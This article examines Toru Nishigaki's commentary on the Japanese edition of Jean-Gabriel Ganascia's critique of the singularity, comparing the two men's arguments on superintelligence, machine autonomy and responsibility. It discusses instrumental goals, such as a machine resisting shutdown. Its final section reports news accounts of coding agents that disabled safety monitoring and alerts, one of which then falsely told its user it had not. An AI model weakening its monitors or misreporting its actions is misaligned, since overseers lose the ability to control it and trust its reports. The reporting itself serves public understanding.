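# Toru Nishigaki and the Japanese Edition of Jean-Gabriel Ganascia's Critique of the Singularity

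## The French book, its Japanese edition and its reception

*Le mythe de la singularité* (2017) is a short book by the French computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia against the idea that machines will soon overtake human intelligence and escape human control. The Tokyo publisher Hayakawa published a Japanese edition the same year, titled 『そろそろ、人工知能の真実を話そう』, roughly "It is time to tell the truth about AI". Toru Nishigaki, an information scholar and professor emeritus of the University of Tokyo, wrote its commentary, having published his own book against the same idea a year earlier. He is a theorist who starts from what information means to living beings, whereas Ganascia is a researcher who builds AI programs.

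### The singularity and its Japanese audience

The technological singularity is a hypothetical moment when machine intelligence passes human intelligence and humans lose control of technical change. Physicists and mathematicians use "singularity" for a point where normal behaviour breaks down, such as the centre of a black hole. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described the mechanism behind the most popular version of the idea, in which a machine that can improve its own design builds a better machine, which builds a still better one, with each generation arriving sooner than the last. The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularised the term in a 1993 essay. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that technology grows exponentially. A quantity that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years and a billionfold in thirty,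 so progress that looks negligible at first can later become too fast for anyone to follow. Kurzweil claimed to find this pattern in computer chips, genome analysis and communication speeds, and used it to date the singularity to 2045.

He predicts that by then genetics, nanotechnology and robotics will together let people overcome ageing and death and merge with machines. *The Grand Hypothesis of "Singularity"* (2015), an explainer in the advertising company Dentsu's magazine *Dentsu-ho*, points out that Kurzweil uses "robotics" almost as a synonym for strong AI, meaning a machine with all the mental functions of a human brain, including self-awareness.

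For some years the idea had only a small following in Japan, among researchers, engineers and people close to Silicon Valley, although according to Dentsu-ho it strongly influenced the "New 30-Year Vision" that the technology group SoftBank released in 2010. Takuya Matsuda of Kobe University reached a wider public in 2012 with *The 2045 Problem: The Day Computers Surpass Humans*, and "2045 problem" became a stock phrase. What the Japanese press called the third AI boom followed. The first two, in the 1950s and the 1980s, had ended in disappointment. Kukita (2017), in *人工知能の倫理* ("The ethics of artificial intelligence"), a survey for an advisory council of Japan's communications ministry, saw one large difference this time, in that companies had put the technology to practical use.

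In January 2015 the magazine of Japan's main computing society ran a New Year feature titled "The future of humanity and ICT: 30 years to the singularity?". Yukio-Pegio Gunji of Waseda University contributed *シンギュラリティ* ("Singularity"). Gunji (2015) granted that the forecast had begun to look believable once computers beat professional players of shogi, or Japanese chess, but objected to picturing a contest between humans and machines. He argued that one party can overtake another only on a single scale of value, and much of human life has no such scale. Two people who eat the same grilled fish have different sensations, and neither is better. Nobody, he reasoned, would stop eating fish because a computer had learned to taste it. Gunji allowed that machines with an alien intelligence may well enter society and interfere with it, but he said living things have always had to cope with intrusions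 from outside, and people will not give way. His argument works better for experience than for employment, since a firm choosing between a clerk and a program does compare them on one scale.

The singularity was already attracting public interest in Japan by 29 September 2015, when WIRED Japan held the Tokyo Singularity Summit at the Toranomon Hills tower, with the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry as co-host. Tickets sold out quickly, the organisers hastily added a satellite room, and more than 600 people came. Dentsu-ho reported that this was the largest crowd for any WIRED Japan event.

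Matsuda spoke there and adopted Kurzweil's timetable. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with human-level intelligence that could pass for a person in conversation, by 2029, and a superintelligence exceeding all of humanity combined by 2045. By his figures, the United States, Europe and Japan invested in research at a ratio of 100 to 10 to 1, and he warned that a country that missed the singularity would fall to the status of a developing nation. "If this continues, Japan's defeat is certain," he said. He placed his hopes in a few Japanese projects, including that of PEZY Computing, which planned to build an exascale supercomputer, one capable of about 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second.

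Ben Goertzel, a leading figure among AGI researchers, told the same audience that the median expert forecast was 2040 for AGI and 2060 for superintelligence. He thought the exact years mattered less than the fact that experts, and no longer just science fiction enthusiasts, were discussing them. Hiroshi Yamakawa, who headed the AI laboratory of the internet company Dwango, described a plan to build a general intelligence from machine-learning modules, each corresponding to a region of the brain. The Dentsu-ho reporter got the impression that experts now debated only when such machines would come, not whether they would. This overstated the agreement, because an event with "singularity" in its name attracts speakers who believe in it, and Gunji's essay had appeared only nine months before.

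Dentsu-ho argued that the real threat to industry was that some of the world's best minds had focused on Kurzweil's hypothesis and were investing enormous sums in testing it. Japanese companies that stayed away could fall behind even if the singularity did not arrive in 2045.

People were still discussing the singularity when Ganascia's book arrived. Google's program AlphaGo had beaten a world champion at Go, and the introduction to Hitachi's interview series with Nishigaki, *AIの真の可能性を見極めよ* ("Discern the true potential of AI"), mentioned both that victory and the fear that AI would surpass human abilities in 2045 and take people's jobs. At the end of 2017 the singularity was still a topic for corporate audiences. In the panel *What is the world's new common sense, "Singularity"?*, Inoue, Saito and colleagues (2017) played down the sensational idea of machines surpassing humans. They regarded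 "exponential thinking", a mindset for producing disruptive innovations, as the essence of the singularity and recommended it. Matsuda was also on the panel.

### The two critics

Ganascia studied both engineering and philosophy. In *Is our human authenticity under threat from artificial intelligence?*, an interview in the hotel group publication La Réserve Magazine, he said AI attracted him because it let him combine the two by analysing thought with the help of machines. His military service also drew him towards AI. His unit examined night-time surveillance images, and he began to wonder whether a recognition system could spare people whole nights in front of a screen. By the time of the book, he was a professor at LIP6, the computer science laboratory of Pierre and Marie Curie University in Paris, and chaired the ethics committee of the CNRS, France's national research organisation.

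Ganascia's research matters for the book because it goes with a particular definition of AI. He told La Réserve Magazine that AI is a scientific discipline that tries to simulate human intelligence with machines, and that whatever intelligence the machines have comes from the people who made them. He gave the example of a project on jazz improvisation, in which researchers began with a model, picked out the musical elements that belong to a given context and combined them according to certain laws. Musicians who commented on the results found them interesting, but Ganascia still regards the experiment as a simulation, which reproduced some aspects of the creative process and helped to explain them. His definition makes the singularity seem implausible almost from the start, so readers who reject it will want further argument.

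Nishigaki took up AI during the boom of the 1980s and has followed it ever since, so he had already seen one period of high expectations end. Hitachi introduces him as a calm observer of the current frenzy. He founded fundamental informatics, a theory of information that starts from the meaning things have for living beings rather than from signals and data, as an engineer would. In 2016 he applied it to the AI boom in a paperback, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence*. According to Kukita's summary, the book briefly explains the basic principles of AI and rejects the faith in a coming superintelligence, along with the optimism and pessimism it produces. Nishigaki had therefore taken a public position on the singularity before he wrote his commentary on Ganascia for Hayakawa.

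### From "myth" to "truth"

The French original of Ganascia's book is titled *Le mythe de la singularité: faut-il craindre l'intelligence artificielle ?* ("The myth of the singularity: should we fear artificial intelligence?"). Éditions du Seuil published it in Science ouverte, a series edited by the physicist Jean-Marc Lévy-Leblond. The research archive HAL has listed the book since 27 April 2017. It runs to 135 pages, with bibliographical notes starting on page 127.

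The publisher's summary is combative. It calls Kurzweil and Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, "technogourous", and puts an exclamation mark after the statement that Kurzweil works at Google. It presents Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates as scientists and entrepreneurs who share the outlook and worry about it. It describes the whole current of thought as a new millenarianism (a belief in an imminent transformation of the world) with a future ahead of it. It then lists questions the reader may want settled, including whether machines will become more intelligent and powerful than people, whether humanity will end up on the margins of a cybersociety, and whether people will reach a kind of immortality by uploading their minds to computers. Such immortality is a central hope of transhumanism, the movement to take humans beyond their biological limits through technology,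 and librarians have catalogued the book under both transhumanism and AI.

When La Réserve Magazine asked Ganascia about the title, he said he does not believe in "any sudden and dramatic pivotal moment" at which machines seize power. He regards the fear of it as the ancient myth of the creature that turns on its creator. The dangers he does see are political, because democratic states have territories and strict rules, while the digital world offers unlimited room to forces that answer to nobody. He also denies that technology follows a fixed course, and says that people remain free to decide what sort of society they want and are therefore responsible for what comes. He does not answer the question in his subtitle with a simple no, but tells readers to watch whoever controls the machines instead of fearing the machines themselves.

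The Japanese title shifts the emphasis from the singularity to AI as a whole. *Sorosoro* means something like "about time now", *jinkō chinō no shinjitsu* is "the truth about artificial intelligence", and *hanasō* is "let us talk". The wording suggests that somebody has put off telling this truth. The main title omits the French title's question about fear and its description of the singularity as a myth, though the word "singularity" was hardly obscure in Japan by 2017. A Japanese buyer could reasonably have expected a general book on what AI can and cannot do, but Ganascia's target is the narrower doctrine of the singularity. A critique of that doctrine can succeed completely and still leave open how capable AI will become, how soon, and with what effects on work or politics.

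It remains unconfirmed who translated the Hayakawa edition, in which month it was published, and whether Nishigaki supervised the translation in addition to writing the commentary. The Japanese surveys and papers discussed below do not describe the commentary's content, and it cannot be safely inferred from Nishigaki's other books. A commentator may endorse a book, correct it or simply explain it to new readers, and Nishigaki, who had a theory of his own, could easily have done all three in a few pages.

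### Reception in Japan

The reception of the Japanese edition is too thinly documented to support any conclusion about the book's influence. The record consists of a few Japanese texts on the same subject from the following two years, none of which mentions Ganascia.

The earliest is Kukita's survey of November 2017, which describes recent books on the ethical, legal and social problems of AI. Publishers were rapidly translating foreign titles, and the survey covers many of them. Books already available in Japanese included James Barrat's warning that a machine smarter than humans would probably destroy them, John Markoff's history of the rivalry between replacing people with computers and equipping people with them, and Jerry Kaplan's proposals for a labour market full of robots. Among Japanese authors, the economist Tomohiro Inoue was predicting mass unemployment and recommending a basic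 income. The clearest opponent of superintelligence in the survey is Nishigaki, with his 2016 book. The survey omits Ganascia's book, but this means little because the book had been out for less than a year and Kukita warns that the selection covers only part of a very large output.

The following year, Ishida (2018) published *The Dissolution of the Self*, a philosophy paper meant to make up for an earlier article on future human-machine hybrids, which had assumed the singularity without discussing its difficulties. The new paper discusses them one by one and, for most of them, follows Nishigaki, whose reasoning Ishida considers the most precise and persuasive available. The bibliography lists five of Nishigaki's books and two Japanese editions of Kurzweil, but not Ganascia's book, even though it is entirely about the singularity and includes Nishigaki's commentary.

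Nishigaki returned to the subject in 2018 with *AI Genron* ("Principles of AI"). Yamamoto's *Book Review: Nishigaki, Toru, AI Genron* goes through the argument in detail, chapter by chapter. It discusses Kurzweil and, at much greater length, the French philosopher Quentin Meillassoux. It does not mention Ganascia, though Nishigaki may still cite him somewhere in the book. The review also reproduces the table of contents, which gives the last chapter's title as "AI no shinjitsu" ("The truth of AI"). The phrase on the cover of the Hayakawa edition is nearly the same, but the words are common enough that the similarity may be chance.

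## Whether machines will surpass human intelligence

The best-known argument for the singularity is based on Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, one of the founders of Intel, noticed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling at a regular pace. Believers in the singularity reason that if computing power keeps doubling while the human brain stays as it is, machine intelligence must at some point surpass ours. Ganascia and Nishigaki both reject this conclusion, but on different grounds.

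### The argument from doubling

The usual illustration is a chessboard with one grain of rice on the first square, two on the second, four on the third and so on, so that square n holds 2<sup>n−1</sup> grains. The tenth square holds 512, roughly a spoonful. The 32nd, halfway through the board, holds a little over two billion, and the 64th holds 2<sup>63</sup>, about 9.2 × 10<sup>18</sup>. Every square holds one grain more than all the earlier squares together, so anyone who judges by the first few rows will badly underestimate the last.

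If computing power doubles every two years, it doubles ten times in twenty years and grows about a thousandfold (2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024). In forty years it grows about a millionfold. If it doubles every eighteen months, another figure often quoted for Moore's law, it grows about ten-thousandfold in twenty years.

The arithmetic also explains why believers worry so little about how powerful the brain is. Suppose a brain does a million times as much computing as today's machine. A million is about twenty doublings, so if computing power doubles every two years, the machine catches up in forty years. If the brain turns out to be a thousand times more powerful than that, the machine needs only ten more doublings, or another twenty years.

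Kurzweil's version is broader than Moore's law. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a study of long-range technological prediction, he accepts that any single technology grows exponentially only for a while before levelling off in an S-shaped curve, but he expects the overall growth to continue as newer technologies take over from older ones. He calls this the law of accelerating returns and traces it from the first chemical structures after the Big Bang, through life, brains and tools, to the singularity he predicts for the 2040s.

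### Why the forecast may fail

The doubling described by Moore's law is not guaranteed to continue. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) grants that the law has held for sixty years, but classes it as an economic and technical regularity rather than a necessary law of nature. Whether it still holds is disputed. Leroux and Larivée (2025) recall in *Les promesses de la singularité technologique*, an article that builds on Ganascia's book, that in 2022 the head of Nvidia declared Moore's law over while promoting new graphics chips, and days later the head of Intel declared it alive while promoting new processors. They add that chip components will sooner or later become as small as physics allows.

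Kurzweil's answer to that last point is that he expects every technology to level off and another to replace it. His confidence therefore rests on the long historical curve, which is the weaker part of his case. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, takes the singularity seriously but warns that Kurzweil's plots depend on which data one selects. Le blog de Benari's *The pseudo-scientific vision of the evolution reviewed by the preachers*, a short and very favourable review of Ganascia's book, objects that Kurzweil leaves out the mass extinctions, which fit no exponential. That objection is weaker than it looks, because a trend can survive setbacks. Selection is a more serious problem, because anyone listing the milestones that led to the present will remember more of the recent ones, and the list will seem to show acceleration even if there was none.

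Even if the doubling continues, computing power is not intelligence, and a pocket calculator that ran a million times faster would still only calculate. Leroux and Larivée argue that exponential growth would make data processing more efficient but not more intelligent, and they draw on Ganascia for the premise. They write that a program that detects cancer on an X-ray gets its ability from medical knowledge that people transferred to it, and that the machine only processes what is already known. This agrees with Ganascia's general view that whatever intelligence machines have comes from their makers.

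The distinction between computing power and intelligence is sound, but it settles little by itself, because more computing power has in practice produced new abilities. Ganascia attributes the revival of AI since 2010 to machines powerful enough to apply deep learning, a method based on many-layered networks of artificial neurons, to enormous quantities of data. Whether machines will surpass humans depends on how ability grows with computing power, which a graph of transistor counts does not show. If every doubling of computing power adds the same fixed amount of ability, exponential growth in computing power gives only linear growth in ability, and machines would still pass humans, though much later than a simple extrapolation suggests. If the gains shrink and ability levels off below the human level, machines would never pass humans.

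Exponential growth does not imply an explosion either. A blog post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) gives the example of a savings account that pays 1% interest. The balance grows exponentially, but the owner never suddenly becomes rich. Computing power has grown much faster, at about 60% a year, but an exponential curve has no point at which steady growth turns into an explosion.

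A stronger argument, which Hutter considers the most compelling one for a singularity, adds feedback. Suppose human researchers double the speed of computers every two years, and machines as capable as those researchers then take over the work. After two years the machines run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes them one year, the next six months, and the next three. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, so infinitely many doublings would occur within that time. Moore's law would then break down through an enormous acceleration rather than the slowdown most people expect. The weak premise is that research speeds up in proportion to computing. Faster processors do not shorten the time needed to run experiments or build chip factories and power stations, and once any of these limits the rate of progress, the intervals stop shrinking.

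One can reject runaway growth in machine intelligence and still expect superhuman machines. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) does so explicitly, arguing against exponential growth in intelligence without predicting that AI will fall short of superhuman ability. Ganascia takes a similar position, though he states it less plainly.

### The founding conjecture of AI

In an essay for *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a special issue of The UNESCO Courier published a year after his book, Ganascia explains what he thinks machines might do. He distinguishes the scientific discipline of AI, which four American researchers launched at a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, from the idea of an artificial being that has intelligence and competes with people. Kurzweil and the advocates of strong AI have revived the second idea, which Ganascia declines to discuss. He writes that,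 "at least for now", it comes from "a fertile imagination" and owes more to science fiction than to experiment.

The discipline of artificial intelligence, on the other hand, rests on the conjecture that people can describe every cognitive function precisely enough to program a computer to reproduce it. For Ganascia, these functions include learning, reasoning, perception, memory, and even scientific discovery and artistic creativity. He takes the conjecture very seriously and writes that in more than sixty years nothing has disproved or irrefutably proved it, and that it remains "both open and full of potential".

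These two positions are hard to reconcile. If the conjecture is true, programmers could in time reproduce every function and combine them all in one machine. Computing power would then matter a great deal, because a program that reasons at human speed on one computer will reason much faster on a better one. Anyone who leaves the conjecture open must therefore accept that a machine might outperform people at everything. Yet the magazine's introduction to the essay gives a flat "No" as Ganascia's answer to whether machines are likely to become smarter than humans.

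Part of the explanation is that Ganascia already concedes that machines, task by task, exceed our cognitive faculties in most fields. He suggests only humour as a dimension of intelligence that may resist analysis. However, he denies that machines have a will of their own. His "no" makes sense as a denial that they will become rivals with their own purposes, but it is much less convincing as a limit on what they can do.

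The history in the essay gives him good reason to distrust forecasts with dates. In 1958 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a machine would be world chess champion within ten years. Seven years later a ten-year-old child beat a computer at chess, and a machine did not defeat the reigning champion until 1997, almost three decades after Simon's deadline. The episode is a reason to doubt Kurzweil's timetable, but not to doubt that machines will eventually surpass human intelligence.

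### Nishigaki on concepts and absolute knowledge

Nishigaki goes further in *AI Genron*, where he argues that AI cannot surpass human knowledge at all. Yamamoto's review sets out the argument, which begins with deep learning. In 2012 researchers at Google fed a large neural network ten million still images from YouTube videos without telling it what any of them showed. One of the network's units came to respond most strongly to cats' faces. Nishigaki disagrees with enthusiasts who concluded that AI had begun to learn the concepts of human society on its own. He says the network had sorted visual patterns, and one of its groups happened to match a human category.

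He illustrates the difference with yellowtail, which Japanese supermarkets sell as *hamachi* when it is farmed and as *buri* when it is wild. This distinction depends on how the fish lived, not just how it looks, so there is no reason to expect a system that groups things by appearance to make it. Nishigaki concludes that deep learning, though useful, works on a different level from human concepts.

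The example is effective against a network that learns only from pictures, though many shoppers could not tell the two apart by eye either and read the label. A language model learns from text in which fishmongers, cooks and customers discuss the difference, and it can explain that difference. Nishigaki could reply that the model is still matching patterns, now in other people's words, and that *hamachi* has a meaning only for a creature that eats. Leroux and Larivée say something similar about ChatGPT, using the Chinese room thought experiment, in which a person who knows no Mandarin answers questions in Mandarin by following a rulebook. But the person's answers are correct, so anyone who replies this way accepts that the model can perform the task and disputes only whether it understands.

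In his central argument about superhuman machines, Nishigaki says AI researchers confuse imitating human knowledge with reaching absolute knowledge, by which he means universal truth that does not depend on any living observer. Kurzweil hopes to build an intelligence beyond ours by reverse-engineering the brain and copying minds into computers. Nishigaki considers this a contradiction, because the human brain is imperfect, so a copy of it will be imperfect too and cannot be expected to lead to absolute knowledge. He also doubts that the copy would capture the mind, because brain science describes from outside what a living being experiences from within.

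In his view, linking many specialised AIs over the internet does not change this. He accepts that such a network may come closer to strong AI than any single machine, but people wrote the descriptions it operates by, and nothing guarantees that it will reach absolute truth.

Nishigaki adapts another argument from the philosopher Meillassoux, who separates outcomes that belong to a set fixed in advance, like the six faces of a die, from new events that no such set contained, like the origin of life. Nishigaki associates machines with the first kind because they calculate probabilities from past data, whereas living beings have to survive in situations that nobody has met before. He concludes that AI cannot go beyond humans in this respect as long as algorithms govern it.

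The argument from absolute knowledge has a serious gap, because a machine can surpass humans without absolute knowledge. It only has to do better than they do. AlphaGo beat the best human players without knowing the perfect move in every position, and students regularly outdo imperfect teachers. Even a faithful copy of an imperfect mathematician would have an advantage over the original if it ran a thousand times faster or if a thousand copies worked together. Nishigaki's reasoning is effective against the claim that AI will become infallible, but not against the more modest claim that machines will do intellectual work better than people.

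In *IA, quo vadis ?*, Andler and Khamassi (2025) distinguish two ways of understanding the project of AI. Under the first, researchers want a synthetic intelligence made of the same stuff as human intelligence and indistinguishable from it. Under the second, they want a substitute that solves problems by whatever means work, and such a substitute can outdo its model, as it has in chess and Go. This distinction helps locate the mistake, because Nishigaki's objections about copying brains apply to the first project, while today's most capable systems belong to the second.

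In parts of Yamamoto's account, Nishigaki says only that there is no guarantee of superhuman intelligence, while in others he rejects the possibility outright. His arguments support the weaker claim, which Ganascia could easily accept. They disagree on the stronger one, since Ganascia leaves open whether the founding conjecture is true and Nishigaki rejects it.

### After ChatGPT

Both men wrote these works before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Ganascia has since returned to the subject. Centre du Luxe's *De l'Intelligence artificielle à la création* (2023) records a talk in Paris on whether a machine can be creative, a question that ChatGPT had made more pressing. Ganascia (2024), in *L'I.A. expliquée aux humains*, a book for general readers, explains how generative AI works, criticises the carbon emissions from its computing, and discusses whether machines will overtake us. SCAI's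 *Professors interviewed in a France Culture podcast* (2025) announced his appearance on a radio programme about general AI, and LaBRI's *Interview in the Science et Vie Special Issue on AI* (2025) reported an interview he gave on the ethics of conversational agents. These notices give his topics but not his conclusions, so whether generative AI has changed his mind is unconfirmed. Nishigaki's views on generative AI are also unconfirmed, so his case can only be judged as he made it in 2018.

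The hardest test of that case comes from mathematics, and some of the evidence predates his book. In 1996 EQP, a theorem-proving program by William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory, proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. EQP used logical search and did not learn from data. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind presented in December 2023, is closer to ChatGPT because it uses a language model. The model writes short programs, an automatic evaluator scores them, and the best go back to the model for improvement. FunSearch found a cap set, a collection of grid points with no three in a line, that was larger than any previously known in eight dimensions.

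These results support the founding conjecture for scientific discovery, one of the hardest items on Ganascia's list, but they do not prove it, because it covers every cognitive function. They also refute the premise that machines only process what people already know, since nobody knew these answers beforehand. Ganascia may never have meant that premise so strictly, since his 2018 essay mentions computers that prove theorems and construct knowledge from masses of data.

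Nishigaki could answer that a proof is one of the possible strings of symbols in a formal system, and so belongs to a set fixed in advance, like a face of the die. But this is also true of every proof a human has written. If his distinction puts mathematical discovery among the things machines can do, then machines can surpass people at some of their most admired work, and the distinction no longer marks a limit on intelligence in the ordinary sense.

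None of this bears on runaway growth. According to the feedback argument, AI will shorten the time each advance takes, but a program can solve a problem that defeated people without making the next one quicker to solve. The mathematics therefore counts against Nishigaki's denial of the possibility but does not address Ganascia's doubts about the forecast.

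## Whether a machine can set its own goals

Ganascia's confidence that machines will not take over depends on the claim that they have no purposes of their own. Nishigaki makes the same claim about every computer, but he bases it on a theory of what living things are.

### Technical and moral autonomy

"Autonomy" comes from the Greek for giving oneself a law. Philosophers since Kant have used the word for a person's capacity to choose the principles they act on, while engineers use it for any machine that works without an operator. Ganascia distinguishes these senses in his essay for The UNESCO Courier. He argues that machines have technical autonomy, which he describes as a chain of physical causes from taking in information to making a decision, but lack moral autonomy because they have no will and remain bound to the objectives people gave them.

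He lists self-driving cars among the achievements of AI. Such a car can detect a cyclist, calculate that they are on a collision course and brake without human intervention. But the passenger chose the destination, and the manufacturer decided that the car should avoid collisions. Although the car can choose a route around a traffic jam, it cannot decide against making the trip.

In the essay, Ganascia responds to three fears about AI. On employment, he answers that work is changing and requires new skills, but is not disappearing. On individual freedom, he thinks people can keep it if they stay alert to intrusions into their private lives. He rejects outright the fear that more intelligent machines will replace humanity, because he thinks machines lack moral autonomy. This argument depends on an unstated premise, that a machine must have a will of its own to threaten humanity. He weakens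 that premise when he grants that machines can "confuse and mislead us" while we make decisions, since they evidently do that without a will.

### Living beings and machines

Nishigaki's argument starts from autopoiesis, or "self-making", a theory that the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed in the 1970s. It holds that a living system continually produces its own components. A cell, for example, makes the membrane and enzymes that keep it going. A machine is "allopoietic", meaning that others make it and it makes things other than itself. In *The Range of Fundamental Informatics*, a paper on systems that combine people and computers, Nishigaki traces autopoiesis to Maturana's work on pigeons. When Maturana shone light into their eyes, he found no clear correlation between its wavelength and the pattern of activity in the retina, whereas an engineer would expect a given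 input to produce a given output. Maturana came to think that the pigeon's nervous system deals with light by reference to its own past experience.

Nishigaki calls a living being a closed system in the sense that it cannot step outside the world it has constructed from its own experience, even though it takes in food and light.

The theory also explains where goals come from. Nishigaki uses "meaning" to refer to value for a living being. When an action turns out to benefit the creature, it acquires value and joins the creature's stock of meanings, which guides the next choice. He calls a system autonomous if it makes its own operating rules in this way, and heteronomous if its rules come from outside. According to Yamamoto, Nishigaki calls machines heteronomous, and also "open" because an outside observer can inspect how they work.

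Nishigaki himself raises the difficulty that learning programs change their rules too, since they adjust their own parameters in response to input. He grants that their next output is almost impossible to predict, but answers that people have also fixed the rule by which the rules change.

Let f<sub>t</sub> be the rule a program applies at step t, and x<sub>t</sub> the input it receives, so that its output is f<sub>t</sub>(x<sub>t</sub>). Learning replaces the old rule with a new one, f<sub>t+1</sub> = U(f<sub>t</sub>, x<sub>t</sub>), where U is the learning procedure. Anyone who has the starting rule f<sub>1</sub>, the procedure U and a complete record of the inputs can calculate f<sub>2</sub>, then f<sub>3</sub>, and every later rule up to the present, and will get the same answer whenever they do it. Programmers do a small version of this calculation whenever they debug.

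Nishigaki argues that nobody can write down U for a living being. Its behaviour depends on its past operation as well as on past stimuli. The rules by which it changes its rules, which Yamamoto calls meta-rules, also change, in ways that no outsider can observe or predict. An observer can learn the creature's habits and make good guesses, but cannot calculate what it will do.

When a self-driving car brakes for a child, its engineers can later run the recorded sensor data through the same software and get the same braking command at the same instant. If the car has since learned from the day's driving, they can rebuild the version that was running when it braked. If a dog that crosses the street at the same place every morning one day sits down and will not move, its owner may suspect tiredness or an unpleasant smell, but cannot return the dog to its earlier state and repeat the walk. Nishigaki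 gives a similar example of a pet that may one day refuse its favourite food. The owner can only guess whether the animal is full, unwell or has changed its tastes.

The example makes the argument seem stronger than it is. Dependence on past operation does not distinguish the dog from the car, because f<sub>t</sub> also reflects the program's history. The argument therefore depends on the claim that no outsider could ever know the dog's version of U. A neuroscientist who regards the dog as a physical system will say that its U is unknown and extremely complicated, but that does not make it unknowable. Nishigaki's objection that brain science misses inner experience does not support the claim, because one can predict behaviour without sharing the experience behind it.

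He also points out that "to program" literally means to write beforehand, so a computer handles each new situation with logic somebody prepared in advance. *The Future of Kokoro in the AI Era*, Nishigaki's short text on whether machines can have a *kokoro* (heart or mind), calls automated driving highly promising but still unable to handle sudden changes in the environment. This supports his theory only weakly, because living things can fail in the same way, as when deer freeze in headlights, and engineers could fix this problem in cars without bringing them any closer to being alive.

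### The same verdict by different routes

Ganascia and Nishigaki agree that machines do not set their own goals, though Ganascia asks who assigned the goals and Nishigaki asks what sort of system could have any. Kawashima, who later wrote a book on AI ethics with Nishigaki, combines the two ideas in *Foundations of the ethical issues regarding artificial intelligence* (2016). The paper describes the AI of the current boom as allopoietic machines that must produce outputs according to purposes set by humans.

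Ganascia's test is easier to apply, but it does not explain why employees, who also work towards objectives set by others, are still thought to have a will. Nishigaki's theory can explain this. He observes that staff in a company meeting have to keep to the subject, so from the company's standpoint they behave rather like heteronomous systems, but each of them remains free to think anything. The company's aims constrain people who already have aims of their own, whereas a computer has only the aims it is assigned.

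The drawback is that Nishigaki's case depends heavily on one property, autopoiesis. In a book chapter comparing humans and machines, Kawashima finds that both can reason logically, learn, copy information and use feedback to reach a target. A human body stays near 36 degrees whether the air is at 0 or at 40, and an air conditioner does much the same for a room. Kawashima allows that "autonomy" applies to both, though in different senses, and finds only autopoiesis missing from every existing machine.

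The two tests could therefore give different results. If a program rewrote its own objectives until they no longer resembled anything its makers had asked for, Ganascia would have trouble saying it was still bound to assigned goals. Nishigaki would still call it heteronomous, as long as people had written the rewriting procedure. If engineers built a system that produced and maintained its own parts, Nishigaki would have to reconsider, but Ganascia could still ask where its aims had come from.

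### Who answers for a machine

If an AI system misdiagnoses a patient, somebody has to take responsibility, but Nishigaki argues that it cannot be the system. Some programs are complex and opaque enough to be "pseudo-autonomous", but they lack the autonomy of living things, so it makes no practical sense to credit them with free will or hold them accountable. According to Yamamoto, *AI Genron* also considers a less demanding standard, under which anyone who could have chosen otherwise is responsible. Nishigaki thinks a program does not meet it either, because it only follows its algorithm.

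Nishigaki worries that such a system can still be blamed. An investor who loses money may blame an AI's instructions, perhaps without having known at the time that they came from one. When people and programs both contribute to a decision, it may become impossible to separate their shares, and he fears that the concept of responsibility could then collapse. A few people could use AI to dominate others while nobody answered for the damage. He says that AI might disguise racial discrimination, and warns that scoring individuals on their education, medical history and other data could create new forms of discrimination. Yamamoto concludes that those who operate AI will come to use it to avoid responsibility.

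A bank that turns down a loan can blame its model, although its managers chose the model, approved the data and set the threshold. The remedy has to target those managers. In *AIと倫理* ("AI and ethics"), Sakurai of Meiji Gakuin University explains that Nishigaki uses "AI ethics" to mean people making social norms out of human empathy, not a code for AI to obey.

This is the most useful part of Nishigaki's position, and it does not really depend on autopoiesis or any other theory of life. Courts punish companies, which are not organisms, because a fine changes what a company does. By the same reasoning, the case against punishing a program is that it would achieve nothing and would let the program's owners escape punishment.

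### Harm without a will

A machine can also do great damage by pursuing exactly the goal that people gave it. In Bostrom's deliberately absurd example, a superintelligent machine with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible turns everything within reach into paperclips, including people. People who state a goal leave out most of what they care about, so the machine can choose the most effective means even if its owners would hate them. Money, computing power and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal, since a machine that is off makes no paperclips. A machine could therefore resist its owners because doing so helped it reach the goal they had set.

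Ganascia's distinction does not answer this objection, because it shows at most that a machine does not choose its final goals. The danger comes from intermediate goals, which nobody assigned and which any system that makes plans has to set for itself, as even the self-driving car does when it picks a detour. Ganascia could reply that the people who specified the goal badly are at fault. He would be right about the blame, but that does not make the machine any safer. Whether the harm could ever threaten humanity depends on how capable such machines become and what people connect them to, and their lack of a will does not settle either question.

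Nishigaki's classification still stands, because it does not imply that heteronomous systems are safe. His view of prediction is more open to criticism. His paper cites nothing later than 2012, so the learning programs he had in mind were much simpler than today's networks. In principle one can still calculate what a trained network will do with a given input, but in general the only reliable way is to run it, which gives the answer only for that input. With a vocabulary of ten thousand words there are 10<sup>400</sup> possible sequences of a hundred words, most of them gibberish, and nobody can test more than a tiny fraction even of the sensible ones. The inputs also come largely from people, who are unpredictable according to Nishigaki's own theory, so a system in which people and machines work together must be unpredictable too. Replaying the record helps investigators reconstruct an accident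 but does little to help them predict one.

Training can also produce behaviour that people did not intend. Engineers write a procedure that adjusts a network's parameters until the network scores well, but it can score well by learning something other than what they meant. For Nishigaki, such a network is still heteronomous because outsiders fixed the procedure. For Ganascia, the problem is more serious because the network's behaviour may not correspond to any objective anyone assigned.

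### The agents that weakened their monitors

In October 2026 OpenAI reported two incidents involving its own coding agents, programs that carry out tasks with little or no supervision. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents considered whether to preserve the safety monitoring, but took routine instructions as permission to weaken it. One had earlier been told not to send messages during a search, and treated this as a reason to switch off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. The other removed a monitor so that the program it was moving would match a reference version, then falsely told the user that it had not removed it.

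OpenAI said this might be what it calls "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation yet. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that the company had also seen agents launch software with monitoring switched off several times. OpenAI was still trying to find out whether the models were overzealous in following instructions or had a particular tendency to evade monitoring.

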